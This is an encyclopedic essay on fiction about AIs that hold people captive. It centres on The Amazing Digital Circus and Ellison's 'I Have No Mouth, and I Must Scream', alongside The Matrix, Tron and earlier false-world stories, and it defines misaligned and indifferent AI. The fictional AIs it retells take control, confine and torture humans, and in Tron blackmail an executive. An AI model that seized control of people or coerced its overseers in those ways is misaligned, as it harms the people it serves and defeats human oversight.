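# Fiction about AI that holds people captive in simulated worlds

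## What is an AI-captivity story, and why are these works named together?

An AI-captivity story is a work of fiction in which an artificial mind keeps human beings, or copies of them, somewhere they cannot leave. *The Amazing Digital Circus*, an Australian animated web series that ran from October 2023 to June 2026, opens with a clear example. A woman puts on a virtual-reality headset and finds herself in a brightly coloured circus, in the body of a cartoon jester. An AI called Caine runs the circus as its ringmaster, and his head is a set of false teeth with eyes and a top hat. The woman pulls at her head and asks, "How do I take this headset off?" (quoted in *Amazing Digital Circus, The*, the show's entry in SF Encyclopedia, an online reference work on science fiction). She can't take it off, and she can't remember her name either, so Caine gives her a new one, Pomni.

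Writers have told stories of roughly this kind for more than a century. Two of the best known are Harlan Ellison's short story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967), in which a military supercomputer torments the last five people alive, and the Wachowskis' film *The Matrix* (1999), in which most of humanity lives inside a simulation without knowing it. People who write about the *Circus*, whose first episode drew over 317 million YouTube views in seven months, often mention one or both. They also mention *Lost* (2004–2010), a television drama about plane-crash survivors on a strange island, though no AI runs the island.

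### The definition and four questions

The captor in an AI-captivity story must be an AI that runs the confinement and decides what happens to the captives. A story about a human jailer with a powerful computer doesn't qualify, nor does one in which people hold an AI prisoner. The AI also has to keep people captive. The *Terminator* films, probably the most famous stories about a hostile AI, fall outside the definition because Skynet, their military AI, mainly wants to kill people.

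Beyond that the definition is loose on purpose. The captives may be comfortable. They may have no idea that they are captives. The place may be a real cave, or it may be a simulated world, meaning surroundings that a computer produces and that someone experiences as a place. Four questions bring out how one such story differs from another:

1. Who is the captor? It helps to know what its makers wanted as well as what they got. Ellison's computer, AM, began as a machine for waging war. One of the captives in the *Circus* turns out to have been a programmer at the company that made Caine, which was trying to build "creative AI", and he calls Caine its "first semi-successful attempt".
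2. What is the place of confinement, and do the people in it know what it is?
3. Why does the captor keep people at all?
4. Is there a way out? Here real exits need separating from apparent ones. Pomni glimpses a red door marked "Exit" soon after she arrives. Caine made it because the captives wanted an exit, and he never decided what to put behind it.

The question about motive is probably the most important, since the answers to the others tend to follow from it. A captor that wants revenge has no reason to give its captives a way out. Captives need to be awake, and preferably happy, if the captor wants applause, but not if it only wants their body heat.

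### Some terms from the study of AI

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any human at nearly every mental task, including science, planning, persuasion and engineering. An AI doesn't need to be superintelligent to control a simulated world. An administrator of ordinary ability can raise mountains or delete people in it, just as a mediocre game designer is all-powerful inside the game. Caine can rebuild his captives' surroundings in an instant, but he is hopeless at working out what they feel. AM fits the term better because its power reaches into the physical world, where it absorbed its rival computers and wiped out nearly everyone on Earth.

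A misaligned AI pursues goals its makers did not intend. It need not be malicious or conscious, or have suddenly awakened. An AI that does exactly what its training rewarded is misaligned if the training rewarded the wrong thing. AM is an extreme case, because its builders wanted a weapon against their enemies and it turned on the builders too. Caine is harder to classify. He comes up with his own ideas, as his makers wanted, but they presumably did not want him to trap people in a circus.

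An indifferent AI doesn't care whether people are helped or harmed, much as a construction crew that paves over an anthill has nothing against ants. A hateful AI has some reason to keep people around, and so does an AI with misguided care, which looks after people in a way they would never have chosen. Indifference on its own gives no such reason, so an indifferent AI would hold people captive only if they were useful to it. This is more or less the position of the machines in *The Matrix*, which draw electricity from human bodies.

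A copied mind is a running computer copy of a person's mind, made either while the original lives on or after the original has died. The copy remembers everything the original remembered up to the moment of copying, and from then on the two have separate lives. Philosophers disagree about whether such a copy would be the same person. In a captivity story, it matters more that a copy has no body waiting for it, so "going home" may not mean anything. The last episode of the *Circus* confirms that its captives are such copies and that their originals have gone on with their lives. Pomni has no headset to remove, so her question about it never had a good answer. The Winter Is Coming review describes the premise as people who put on a headset and cannot take it off, which is how it looks to the characters for most of the series.

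### What the creator named, and what critics added

According to Looper's *The Amazing Digital Circus' Inspiration Is A Deeply Disturbing Story*, Gooseworx, the animator who created, wrote and directed the *Circus*, told Forbes that the show crossed Ellison's story with "the aesthetic of an 'I Spy' book", a reference to the children's picture puzzles crammed with toys and small objects. She kept the story's situation but changed the AI's motive. On the social network X, she wrote that the show was "very inspired by" the story, but "instead of AM being a living embodiment of hate", its AI is "a fun-loving wacky little guy".

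Her other acknowledged influences are mostly visual. In an interview for Cartoon Brew's *The Amazing Digital Circus*, within two weeks of the pilot's release, she talked about the look of old toys and about computer animation from the 1990s and early 2000s, which she liked because it looked "kinda bad and creepy" and had no creative restraint. The studio's pitch, on Glitch's *The Amazing Digital Circus* page, is "What if it was Toy Story, but everyone was a jerk?" Neither source mentions *The Matrix* or *Lost*, but this is weak evidence that she wasn't thinking of them. A short interview about animation style leaves a lot out, and anyone who writes about a simulated world after 1999 has *The Matrix* somewhere in the background. Still, she has claimed Ellison's story as an influence, whereas other people made the comparisons to the film and the television series.

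Writers mostly made these comparisons in passing. *Oh Wow, 'Amazing Digital Circus' Is the Number One Movie at the Box Office* (Colbert, 2026), a Gizmodo news item of 5 June about the finale's cinema takings, had to explain the show quickly to readers who had never heard of it. Colbert called it "a lot like *Lost*", with an ensemble of characters working through their personal baggage while they try to escape. He also credited it with the energy of Ellison's story, whose title he got slightly wrong. *Channel 366*, from the cult-film site 366 Weird Movies, described the show as a mix of *Lost*, Looney Tunes and two other series about people who cannot leave a place, *From* and *The Prisoner*. It did not mention Ellison, but said that the *Circus* develops the ideas of *The Matrix*. It favoured a comparison with *Dispatches from Elsewhere*, a 2020 drama about strangers drawn into an elaborate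 game.

*Why We Need To Understand The Amazing Digital Circus* (Moonlight, 2026), an essay for the site Film Threat, grouped Ellison's story with *The Matrix* and left out *Lost*. Moonlight was interested in why teenagers watch the series. He observed that Alice wakes up from Wonderland, whereas in the newer stories "the loop is the point", and he thought young people recognised their own lives in that. TheWrap's *'The Amazing Digital Circus: The Last Act' Review* called the series a "modern riff" on Ellison and mentioned *Lost* only in a joke about disappointing finales.

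None of these four writers names all three works, so a reader gets the trio only by combining articles that each name two. The writers also use each work to describe a different part of the *Circus*. Ellison's story stands for the captor, an AI with total control over a handful of people. *The Matrix* stands for the false world. *Lost* stands for the puzzle-box series, a serial drama whose central mystery is the nature of the place where the characters are stuck, and for the mixed group of strangers who have to live together while they work it out. These comparisons describe the *Circus* fairly, but they are very little evidence that the older works resemble one another, because each can resemble the *Circus* in a different respect.

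The shorthand can also mislead readers about the *Circus* itself. TheWrap, which could draw on the whole series, described an AI that wants to entertain its captives and does not understand their terror. Caine does deliberately torment them near the end, but out of hurt feelings, and it doesn't last. When only the pilot was out, Looper reasoned from the Ellison connection that Caine seemed to keep the players alive in order to torture them, and wondered whether the series might end as Ellison's story does, with one captive left alone to suffer. That was a reasonable guess from the setting but a poor guide to Caine's motive.

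### How far apart the works are

Ellison's five prisoners are held in a real place rather than a simulation. EBSCO's *I Have No Mouth and I Must Scream*, a library reference entry on the collection that contains the story, places them below the surface of the earth, inside the computer AM, which has tortured them for 109 years. Their caverns and hunger are real, and they know who is doing this to them. The people in *The Matrix* believe they are living ordinary lives at the end of the twentieth century, and the secrecy helps the system keep them quiet. The island in *Lost* is also a physical place, but Jacob, who draws people to it, is a guardian with supernatural powers who was born human, so *Lost* is not an AI-captivity story by the definition above.

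| Work | Captor | Place | Motive | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967) | AM, a military supercomputer | Real caverns inside the machine | Hatred of humanity | Only death, which AM tries to prevent |
| *The Matrix* (1999) | The machines that won a war against humanity | Bodies in pods, minds in a simulated city | Electricity from human bodies | Yes, with help from people already free |
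| *Lost* (2004–2010) | No AI; Jacob, the island's guardian | A real island with strange properties | To find his own replacement | Yes, but few manage it and some go back |
| *The Amazing Digital Circus* (2023–2026) | Caine, an AI built to be creative | A simulated circus | To entertain, and to have the captives like him | None; the captives are copies with no bodies outside |

If *Lost* has no artificial captor, science fiction critics have a term, "godgame", that mostly explains why it is regularly named with these works. SF Encyclopedia's *Godgame* traces the term to the novelist John Fowles, who used it for the plot of *The Magus* (1965), in which a rich man on a Greek island leads a young visitor through a series of staged deceptions. The critic R. Rawdon Wilson later gave the form three requirements: a victim, a plot that the victim struggles through and can only react to, and an owner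 of the game who is in some sense present during it and judges the players. The players have not given informed consent. The entry lists *Lost* as a clear television example and also discusses *The Prisoner*, and these are two of the four television series that 366 Weird Movies named.

A story can be a godgame without an AI, or an AI-captivity story without a game. In Greg Egan's "Crystal Nights" (2008), another of the entry's examples, the AIs, which evolved in virtual reality, are the ones being manipulated. *The Matrix* fits the older term badly because its machines don't care how well people live the lives they are given, as long as their bodies keep producing power. Ellison's story fits in part. AM sets ordeals and watches its victims go through them, but they are not deceived about their situation for long.

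The *Circus* comes closer than either. Caine invents the adventures, drops the players into them, hovers nearby and hands out a performance review. But what he really wants is for the players to judge him, and his breakdown begins when he holds a vote for favourite circus character and gets no votes. The setting fits too. SF Encyclopedia notes that islands suit godgames because the owner can control everything on them. *Lost* takes place on an island, and the first *Circus* episode ends with the view pulling back to show the tent and its grounds as an island floating in a void.

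## Where did the idea of a machine-made false world come from?

People suspected that the whole world might be fake long before any machine could fake it. In his *Meditations* (1641), René Descartes imagined a powerful and malicious demon deceiving him, so that the sky, the earth and his own body were illusions. He didn't think this was likely, but he wanted to know whether any belief would survive it. He concluded that his belief in his own existence would, because he had to exist to be deceived. In the twentieth-century version, the brain in a vat, a scientist keeps a brain alive in a tank while a computer feeds its nerves the signals that a body would send. Philosophers mostly use the case to ask how anyone can know they are not in it. Hilary Putnam, in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), used it to make a point about meaning. He argued that a brain that had always lived in a vat could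 not truly think "I am a brain in a vat", because its word "vat" would never have had any connection with real vats.

Unlike Descartes and Putnam, fiction writers had to explain who would go to the trouble of creating such an illusion, and why. For most of the twentieth century, they put humans in charge of it, usually people who wanted to sell or study something.

### Forster's underground rooms

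The earliest story in this line is E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909), though it doesn't quite have a false world in it. Nearly the whole human race lives underground, each person alone in a small hexagonal room. The Machine supplies everything, with buttons for food, clothing, music, literature and a hot bath. When a woman named Vashti feels unwell, a medical apparatus drops from the ceiling. She knows several thousand people but almost never meets one, because they talk through glowing plates and lecture to each other from their armchairs.

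Vashti knows where she is and thinks it is the height of civilisation, but she is wrong about the outside. Everyone believes the surface is dead and its air kills at once, and hardly anyone checks because they consider direct experience rather vulgar. Late in the story, a celebrated lecturer tells his audience to beware of first-hand ideas and to prefer tenth-hand ones.

Vashti's son Kuno paces the railway platform outside his room until he has recovered a sense of distance, then works out that the city's builders must have needed ventilation shafts. He finds a gap in the tiles of a tunnel, trains his arms for the climb, and gets out onto a grassy hollow in what used to be Wessex. The Mending Apparatus, a mass of long white worms, comes up the shaft after him and drags him back along with every loose object in the hollow. He tells his mother that a woman living on the surface came to help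 him and that a worm killed her, but Vashti concludes that he is mad.

When Kuno climbs out, anyone can still visit the surface legally with a respirator and a permit. His offence is finding his own way out. He is threatened with "Homelessness", which means expulsion to the surface without a respirator. Some years later the authorities abolish respirators, and few people mind apart from some lecturers. The Machine's society keeps people inside mainly by making sure they don't want to leave. It has also got rid of most of those who might, by destroying babies who look likely to grow up strong, on the grounds that an athlete would be unhappy there.

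The Machine is a doubtful example of a captor in the sense used here, because Forster never gives it a mind. A Central Committee issues the orders, but the narrator describes it as yielding to pressures that nobody understands. Each engineer knows one part of the Machine, and the people who understood all of it are long dead. Kuno comes nearest to treating it as an agent when he says that "if it could work without us, it would let us die", which would be indifference rather than hatred. The Machine eventually breaks down. The music develops gasping sighs, then the beds fail to appear, and then the communication system stops all over the world. Vashti's door still opens because it works on its own hinge, but she sees a tunnel full of panicking people and shuts it again. She and Kuno finally meet in the dark, where he tells her that there are people alive on the surface, just before an airship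 crashes into the city and kills them both.

Forster's characters look at pictures of a world they know is somewhere else. Laurence Manning went further in "The Man Who Awoke" (1933), where a machine replaces all of a person's senses with electrical impulses and supplies a whole life. But his sleepers ask to be connected, so nobody is deceiving them.

### Pohl's town on a table

The deception is first complete in Frederik Pohl's *The Tunnel Under the World* (1955). Guy Burckhardt wakes on 15 June from a dream about an explosion and goes to work in the town of Tylerton, where the cigar stand sells a brand he has never heard of and the lift plays commercials for unfamiliar sweets. The next morning he wakes from the same dream. It is 15 June again, he has forgotten the day before, and a truck outside is blaring an advert for Feckle Freezers.

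He discovers the truth in stages, beginning by luck when a blown fuse sends him down to the cellar. There he finds that the floor and walls are a thin shell over copper, and that a boat he built himself is now a rough mock-up. He is lying under the hull when the whole town loses consciousness for the night, so the crew that wipes everyone's memory misses him. The next day he knows that yesterday was also 15 June. An acquaintance named Swanson, who has also discovered that the day repeats and has been hiding in a darkroom for weeks, shows him a tunnel to the local chemical plant. There they find reports on advertising campaigns, with sales forecasts that have a better than 99% chance of being within 5% of the true result.

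Burckhardt decides, about half rightly, that advertising men have somehow taken over a living town and are experimenting on its people. He shoots at Dorchin, the man in charge, but hits an employee, who turns out to be a robot. Burckhardt is a robot too. The explosion in his dream really happened, and it killed some 21,000 people. Dorchin copied their minds from their dead brains into robots and rebuilt the town around them, which was easier than using living people, who could have refused. He then lets Burckhardt walk out of the building because there is nowhere to go. The town, Tylerton, stands on a table top, and its people are a few inches high at most. In the last scene it is the morning of 15 June again, and the truck is now advertising a political party.

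Pohl had already distinguished between copied minds and people living away from their own bodies, a distinction that matters in *The Amazing Digital Circus*. The townspeople are copied minds whose originals are dead. The employee Burckhardt shoots is a woman of nearly sixty who lives as a beautiful young robot while her own body sleeps. She could go back to it but never does. Pomni is in neither position, because her original is awake and has carried on without her.

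Dorchin has no wish to hurt anybody. When Swanson begs him not to punish them, the idea puzzles him. He avoids damaging Burckhardt because Burckhardt was expensive, and he built the town small to save money. Wiping the residents' memories every night is an unusually effective way to hold them captive, because the illusion doesn't have to be perfect. Some of the houses are empty inside, but a resident who notices this forgets it by morning.

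### Lem's boxes

Stanisław Lem imagined a false world for minds without bodies. His story about Professor Corcoran first appeared in a Polish collection in 1961, according to BookBrainz's *I (Profesor Corcoran)*, as part of a series about a space traveller named Ijon Tichy. Tichy visits Corcoran's laboratory and sees a row of iron boxes. Each contains an electronic brain that believes it is a person, and a drum sends the brains recorded impulses for everything they see, hear and touch. Corcoran wants to know whether a mind could live in a world made entirely of such signals, and he concludes from the boxes that it could.

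One of the minds in the boxes has guessed the truth, and in his own world he is considered mad. Burckhardt could at least crack the cement off his cellar floor and find a gun, but a mind in a box can't touch anything outside the recordings, and everyone he could tell is part of them. Corcoran suspects that he too may be a box on somebody else's shelf.

Lem then treated the idea as a serious technical forecast. In *Summa Technologiae*, his non-fiction book from the early 1960s, he coined the word "phantomatics" for connecting all of a person's senses to a computer so that they could not tell its signals from ordinary experience. If the person reaches out to check whether a railing is there, the machine supplies the sensation of touching it. Thirty years later, Lem wrote that virtual-reality equipment had proved him right. The philosopher Paisley Livingston argued in an essay that this claim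 was badly overstated. A helmet and a data glove partly fool the eyes and ears, but Lem had originally imagined stimulating the nerves directly and creating an illusion with no detectable end. Lem also conceded that no machine of the 1990s could imitate a person in conversation, an obstacle that looks much smaller now.

Livingston's deeper objection was that people interpret things as they perceive them. Four people can look at the same compact disc player. One sees a black box, another mistakes it for an amplifier, a third recognises what it is, and the last sees John's old player with the scratch that little Tommy made on it. To fool the last person, a machine would need to know that person's history in detail. Perfect phantomatics might therefore be psychologically impossible as well as technically infeasible.

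Pohl had given Burckhardt much the same thought on the bus home. Burckhardt reflects that a life is familiar because of the things that are slightly wrong with it, such as a latch that sticks or a rug that always slips. Tylerton bothers him because "the wrong things were wrong". The objection is therefore strong against a machine that has to deceive someone who remembers a real life. It is much weaker against Corcoran's boxes, which have never known anything except the drum and so have no earlier world for the recordings to get wrong. Later writers who wanted a false world that could last for whole lifetimes mostly had the inhabitants grow up in it.

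Lem returned to the subject in "Non Serviam", about computer-generated beings who live in a world of pure mathematics. Koczanowicz's *Life As Simulacrum* describes how they argue about whether they have a creator and what they would owe him, and some conclude that they would owe him nothing. Their creator, Professor Dobb, listens with some embarrassment, because he will have to end their world when his university stops paying the electricity bill.

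### Galouye's city and the two films

Daniel Galouye's novel *Simulacron-3* (1964), also published as *Counterfeit World*, combines Pohl's business plan with a suspicion much like Corcoran's. A company has built a simulated city full of conscious inhabitants to test opinion without polls. The operators can look through an inhabitant's eyes or enter the city and walk among them. Only one inhabitant knows the city is simulated. The company's head wants to use the machine to win elections and create a one-party state, which is roughly where Pohl's story was heading on its last page.

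The hero, Douglas Hall, takes over the project after its inventor dies in suspicious circumstances. A colleague vanishes while Hall is with him. A reader's review on LibraryThing also mentions disappearing documents, a near-fatal crash and a series of blackouts. Hall has just recovered from what EBSCO's *Counterfeit World by Daniel F. Galouye* describes as stress-related seizures, so he has good reason to doubt his own mind, and he takes some time to accept that his own world is also a simulation, run by somebody in a world above it. Galouye left open how many worlds lie above Hall's. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Virtual Reality* entry calls the series of worlds "potentially endless" and says such stories tend to be about god-like or demonic makers.

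Galouye quite plausibly borrowed from Pohl. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Galouye, Daniel F* entry calls his novel "in a sense" a book-length reworking of Pohl's story. That is a critic's judgement of likeness, not proof of borrowing, but Pohl's story came out in the magazine *Galaxy*, where Galouye himself published in 1959. He is much less likely to have borrowed from Lem. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Lem, Stanisław* entry dates the English translation of the Tichy memoirs to 1982, eighteen years after Galouye's novel. Galouye and Lem probably arrived separately at the idea of a simulator who is himself simulated. It isn't a hard step to take, since anyone who describes a perfectly convincing fake world has to wonder what makes their own world any different.

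How the novel reached the screen is much better documented. Rainer Werner Fassbinder adapted it fairly closely for West German television in 1973 as the two-part *World on a Wire*. His hero, renamed Fred Stiller, escapes because a woman from the world above falls in love with him and puts his mind into the body of the man he was modelled on. Marco Weber and Roland Emmerich, two of the producers of *The Thirteenth Floor* (1999), became interested in the story when they saw Fassbinder's version on its first broadcast.

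*The Thirteenth Floor* moves the action to Los Angeles, where a company has built a simulation of the city in 1937. Shortly before he is murdered, the simulation's inventor leaves a message with a bartender inside it, who reads the message and learns that he is artificial. Hall eventually follows the inventor's instructions and drives to a place he would never normally think of going, where he sees the landscape turn into a crude wireframe drawing. He learns that his own world is one of thousands of simulations, and the only one whose inhabitants have built a simulation themselves. The killer is David, a man from the real world who has been taking over Hall's body to act out his fantasies. When David dies while inside Hall's body, Hall wakes up in David's, in 2024. The picture then shrinks to a thin line, as if somebody had switched off a monitor.

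The film's origins go back thirty-five years, though it can look like an imitation of *The Matrix* because it opened in the United States about two months later.

### Tool and jailer

In nearly all of these stories, the machine does what its owner wants. Dorchin sells test results, Corcoran and Dobb do research, and Hall's employer wants to replace the opinion poll. In Philip K. Dick's *Time Out of Joint* (1959), a government fakes a whole town around one man because it needs him to keep predicting where missiles will land, and he can bear to do that only if he thinks he is solving a newspaper puzzle. In *The Thirteenth Floor*, the machine serves a person's private amusement.

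Because the operators in these stories are human, captives can resist or escape them in ways that wouldn't work on a nonhuman operator without a body. A captive can point a gun at Dorchin, and can learn what he wants and fears. Stiller and Hall both escape by taking over the body of the man who was tormenting them.

Most of the early false-world stories are closer to the reverse of AI-captivity stories. In Pohl, Lem and Galouye, the prisoners are artificial or copied minds, and the jailers are people who mostly haven't considered whether they are doing anything wrong.

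For a long time, the captor in these stories was a person rather than a machine. In the *Doctor Who* serial "The Deadly Assassin" (1976), the Doctor sends his mind into a dream-like computer-generated world called the Matrix, more than twenty years before the Wachowskis' film used the name. The enemy who controls the landscape there is another member of his own species. Greg Egan's *Permutation City* (1994) has the most carefully worked-out copied minds of the period, which he calls Copies. Most are of rich people who were dying. They live in simulated surroundings that run at best seventeen times slower than real time, on computing power that is traded on a world exchange. A Copy with a good trust fund is fairly safe. A poor one moves to whichever computers are cheapest that day, runs more slowly still, and may have to stop altogether until prices fall. No law gives a Copy any rights. Egan's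 main character, Paul Durham, experiments on Copies of himself and removes one Copy's option of switching itself off, which makes him the captor of someone who was the same man until the scan.

Meanwhile, other writers imagined machines that held people captive in real places. Forster's Machine (1909) confines people but apparently has no mind. Jack Williamson's robots in "With Folded Hands" (1947) have minds and confine people to keep them safe. Ellison's AM (1967) also has a mind, but it acts out of a grudge against humanity. None of the three needs a simulation, because their captives are physically within reach.

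The two lines had met by 1982 at the latest, in Disney's *Tron*. The Master Control Program, which began as a chess program, has taken over a company's computer system and forces captured programs to fight in games. When a human programmer, Flynn, tries to break in, it uses a laser to convert him into data and puts him in the games too. He gets home only after he and a program called Tron destroy the Master Control Program. The programs know they live in a computer, and the Master Control Program persecutes them for believing that human "Users" exist outside it. In Forster's story, by contrast, people came to worship their machine. The Master Control Program nominally answers to a company executive, whom it blackmails. Unlike Pohl's and Galouye's stories, *Tron* has no population that mistakes the false world for the real one. *The Matrix* combined such a population with a machine captor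 for a mass audience in 1999.

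## Why does the computer in "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" torture its prisoners?

Harlan Ellison's computer AM tortures its prisoners because it hates the species that built it, and it keeps five people alive so that it has someone to punish. AM wants little besides hurting them, unlike the captor in Frederik Pohl's "The Tunnel Under the World", an advertising man with no wish to hurt anyone. Pohl published Ellison's story twelve years after his own came out, when he was editor of the magazine *If*.

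The story appeared in March 1967, with cuts. Darren Harris-Fain, in *Created in the Image of God* (1991), compared the printed versions and found that Pohl had removed a reference to masturbation and any sign that one of the captives used to be gay. Pohl also toned down the narrator's insults to the only woman. According to Ellison, Pohl was worried about the mothers of *If*'s young readers. Ellison put the material back in later editions. In 1968 the story won a Hugo Award, which science fiction fans vote on. Ellison liked to say that he wrote it in one night, though he said in his original introduction that it took a year and a half.

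### From three war computers to one

Gorrister, one of the captives, repeatedly tells another captive, Benny, the history of the computer, AM. The Cold War became a third world war, which grew too complicated for people to manage. The Americans, Russians and Chinese each built an underground computer to run their side of it and kept adding parts until the machinery had honeycombed the planet. One day AM became conscious, linked the three systems into a single mind, and used them to kill everyone except four men and one woman, whom it brought down inside itself.

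The computer's name, AM, first stood for Allied Mastercomputer, then for Adaptive Manipulator, and then for Aggressive Menace once people came to fear it. The computer kept the letters because they spell "am", as in Descartes's "I think, therefore I am".

The story opens 109 years later. The five have not eaten for five days, and Nimdok, the captive the others know least about, is convinced there is canned food in distant ice caverns. They set off on foot. AM shows them a false image of Gorrister's corpse, hanging upside down with its throat cut. When Benny tries to climb to the surface, AM destroys his eyes. It creates a gigantic bird whose wings stir up a hurricane, and gives the captives bows and arrows and a water pistol to fight it with. They eventually find the cans but have no can opener.

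Benny, mad with hunger, attacks Gorrister and starts to eat his face. Ted, the narrator, realizes that death is the only way out and that he can provide it. He kills Benny and Gorrister with a spear of ice. Ellen, the only woman, kills Nimdok the same way, and then Ted kills her. AM cannot revive any of them. It turns Ted into a soft, slow-moving creature that cannot hurt itself, and it distorts his sense of time, so he can only guess that some hundreds of years have passed. His last words to the reader are the story's title.

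### The gap in AM's power

AM has almost complete control over living bodies. It keeps its five prisoners from ageing and can reshape them as it likes. Benny was a brilliant theorist, and AM has turned him into something like an ape. Gorrister was a conscientious objector who planned ahead and cared about causes, and AM has made him indifferent to everything.

But AM can't create life. Harris-Fain thinks this explains why Ellen has had no children in 109 years, when one would expect AM to want more people to torture. AM also can't leave the Earth, and it seems unable or unwilling to destroy itself. Nor can it raise the dead, which Ted exploits.

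For more than a century AM has stopped its captives from killing themselves, but it fails to stop them from killing one another. The story never suggests that it couldn't have done so with a little warning. John Ower, in *Manacle-Forged Minds* (1974), attributes Ted's success to shock, since he has only a few seconds to kill Ellen before AM recovers. Ted's plan therefore depends both on surprising AM and on AM being unable to revive the dead. Surprise alone would not work against a captor that could bring people back, as the operator of a simulated world presumably could if it had saved copies of them. AM prevents its captives from killing one another as soon as it notices that they can, but by then only Ted is left.

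### Why AM hates people

AM states its hatred of people most directly after the hurricane has knocked Ted out, but it doesn't give a reason. It enters his mind as a steel pillar covered in neon lettering. In the message, which Scientific American's *Neuroscience in Fiction* quotes, AM says that it contains 387.44 million miles of printed circuits, and that the word "hate" engraved on every nanoangstrom of them, a length far smaller than a proton, would not equal a billionth of what it feels.

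Ted says AM has made him understand why it tortures its prisoners. People gave the machine a mind by accident. It killed nearly all of them in a rage and found it was still trapped. "He could not wander, he could not wonder, he could not belong," Ted explains in the version Ower quotes.

Ellison later rewrote part of this passage. In the early printings, people had allowed AM to think "but to do nothing with it". From 1979, the complaint was that they had built a thinking machine and there was "nothing it could do with that creativity". The change makes what sounded like a prohibition sound more like an oversight by people who built a creative mind without considering what it would do. Caine, Gooseworx's reworking of AM in *The Amazing Digital Circus*, does have an occupation, which is running the circus.

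In both versions, AM is a prisoner as well as a jailer. In Toperzer's *Interview with Harlan Ellison* (2013), Ellison called AM frustrated and compared it to "the unloved child of a family that doesn't pay it any attention". He said it had built itself a universe inside the planet and had nowhere to go.

Ellison's second explanation was that people had programmed AM with their own flaws. He made the same point about his unproduced screenplay of Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot*, saying that mad programmers would produce mad machines. On this account, AM might have been cruel even if it had been free to roam the galaxy. Ted has a third theory, that all machines have always loathed the soft creatures who made them. Harris-Fain finds it hard to imagine a toaster or refrigerator bearing such a grudge and suspects that Ted is projecting his own hatred.

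The first explanation is probably the strongest, because it accounts for what AM does after it has won. If AM had only inherited its makers' aggression, it could have stopped when it ran out of enemies. Instead, it keeps five people alive to torture, because killing the rest has left it as trapped as before.

AM watches its captives very closely. An indifferent machine would not have worked out which changes would most humiliate a theorist and a pacifist, or minded losing four people it had no use for. AM's hatred makes it depend on its captives, which is why Ted can hurt it.

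Ellison made this slightly less clear in the 2013 interview. He said that AM is a god-like figure, that he had given God the characteristics of an uncaring universe, and that AM acts at random. Randomness explains AM's choice of victims better than its treatment of them. The story never explains why AM picked these five, and nothing in it shows that any of them helped build the computers. Once AM has them, though, it tailors the torments to each person.

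### How far to believe Ted

Almost all of this depends on the account of Ted, an unreliable narrator. He insists that AM has left his mind alone and that the other four are in league against him, and then he starts crying. Diane Andrews Henningfeld argued in a 2002 critical essay that the ending depends on whether he is sane. If he is, he gave up his own chance of death to free the others, but if not, he may have murdered them out of paranoia. Ted has doubts himself. He couldn't read Ellen's expression as she died, and he hopes it was a thank-you.

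Henningfeld then went further, arguing that the story gives readers no outside facts to check Ted's account against, so they can't be sure that there were ever five survivors, or that any of it happened outside his head.

Ted narrates everything except the images of punched tape that divide the text, which Ellison called AM's "talkfields". In teleprinter code, one tape reads "I think, therefore I am" and the other gives the same sentence in Latin. The magazine printed the story without them, and many later editions garbled or misplaced them until *The Essential Ellison* printed them correctly in 1987. The critic Joann Cobb observed that readers can't decipher the tapes and so have to rely on Ted to interpret AM. The decoded tapes give some support to Ted's claim that AM is conscious, but they don't mention hatred.

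Henningfeld's most radical doubt cannot be refuted, but accepting it would make every question about the plot pointless, including the question of AM's motive. Ellison seems not to have gone that far. He told Toperzer that anything Ted says may be a delusion, but in the same conversation he called the killings "an act of great mercy", which they could be only if the others existed and were suffering. It seems more useful to accept Ted's rough account of events while doubting what he says about other people's feelings.

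Ted's narration seems least reliable when he describes Ellen. He calls her a slut, claims that she enjoys having sex with all four men, and resents her for preferring Benny. Ellison said that she is the only really decent one of the five, a Black woman who cares about the others and tries to ease their pain. The plot mostly supports Ellison's view. When Ted starts killing the others in the ice cavern to free them from AM, Ellen joins in without any instructions from him and kills Nimdok before AM can react.

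But readers have to reach this view despite the narrator's constant insistence otherwise, and some never do. Ower, a careful critic in other respects, introduced Ellen as "a vicious trollop", as though Ted's opinion were a fact about her. Ted's unreliability also doesn't answer the complaint that Ellen's part in the group is mainly sexual, whereas Benny has a lost career and Gorrister has lost causes. Ellison could have given her a past that showed through Ted's contempt, but in the story he hardly did.

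On the journey, two of the men carry Ellen while the other two walk in front and behind, so that any trap will catch one of them first. Ower took this as chivalry, and Harris-Fain as a sign that Ted cares for her more than he admits. Neil Baird, in an essay for Strange Horizons, saw men guarding the only person they can still control. He read AM as a metaphor for patriarchy, a system that makes men crave control and fear losing it, and so cuts them off from women and each other. He saw Ted's final isolation as the extreme result. Baird's account explains Ted's jealousy of Benny well. It explains AM less well, since AM has no obvious interest in whether the men control anything.

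### A god, a double and a hell

AM plays at being the God of the Bible, especially of the book of Exodus, and treats its five prisoners as a people chosen for punishment. It appears as a burning bush and sends manna that tastes of boiled boar urine. After an earthquake swallows Ellen and Nimdok, angels bring back their mangled bodies to the sound of "Go Down Moses". The computer's name also recalls Exodus, where God tells Moses that he is "I AM THAT I AM".

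In his 1976 essay "The Computer as a Symbol of God", the critic Charles Brady argued, by Harris-Fain's account, that Ellison was attacking a false idea of God as a puppet-master, and that the story was therefore not really blasphemous. Harris-Fain thought Ellison meant it to be blasphemous. He is probably right, since Ellison called himself an atheist and, when he voiced AM, based the performance on a remark he credited to Mark Twain, that the state of the world shows God to be "a malign thug".

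Ower used the comparison to explain AM's misery. The God of Exodus is alone but complete, and needs nobody. AM is just as alone, but people made it and set its limits, and it can perceive the world but never take part in it. Ower argued that human minds are isolated in the same way, but that people's bodies give them ways out through sex, imagination and finally death. AM has none of these, so Ower thought its contempt for people was envy, above all of their ability to die. As evidence he pointed to its fury when four of its five prisoners die. That isn't very strong evidence, since AM would be furious at losing them even if it didn't envy them. AM's habit of cutting out pieces of its own circuitry is better evidence, which Ower took as a sign that it wants to destroy itself and can't.

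Harris-Fain argued that Ted and AM are mirror images. Both are full of hatred and paranoia, and neither can die. Ellison used the odd word "chittering" to describe both their minds. AM's builders sank shafts into the Earth, and when AM looks into Ted's mind, it finds a pit with things gibbering at the bottom. By the end, both need to scream and neither has a mouth; AM can express itself only through violence and unreadable tape. The killings set Ted apart from AM, because he takes on an eternity of torment to spare the others, even though he hates them at least some of the time. Harris-Fain concluded that Ted is morally superior to the machine, and that Ellison had good reason to call this "a positive, humanistic, upbeat story". The parallels in wording are persuasive, but the conclusion is less certain because it relies on Ted's account of his motives.

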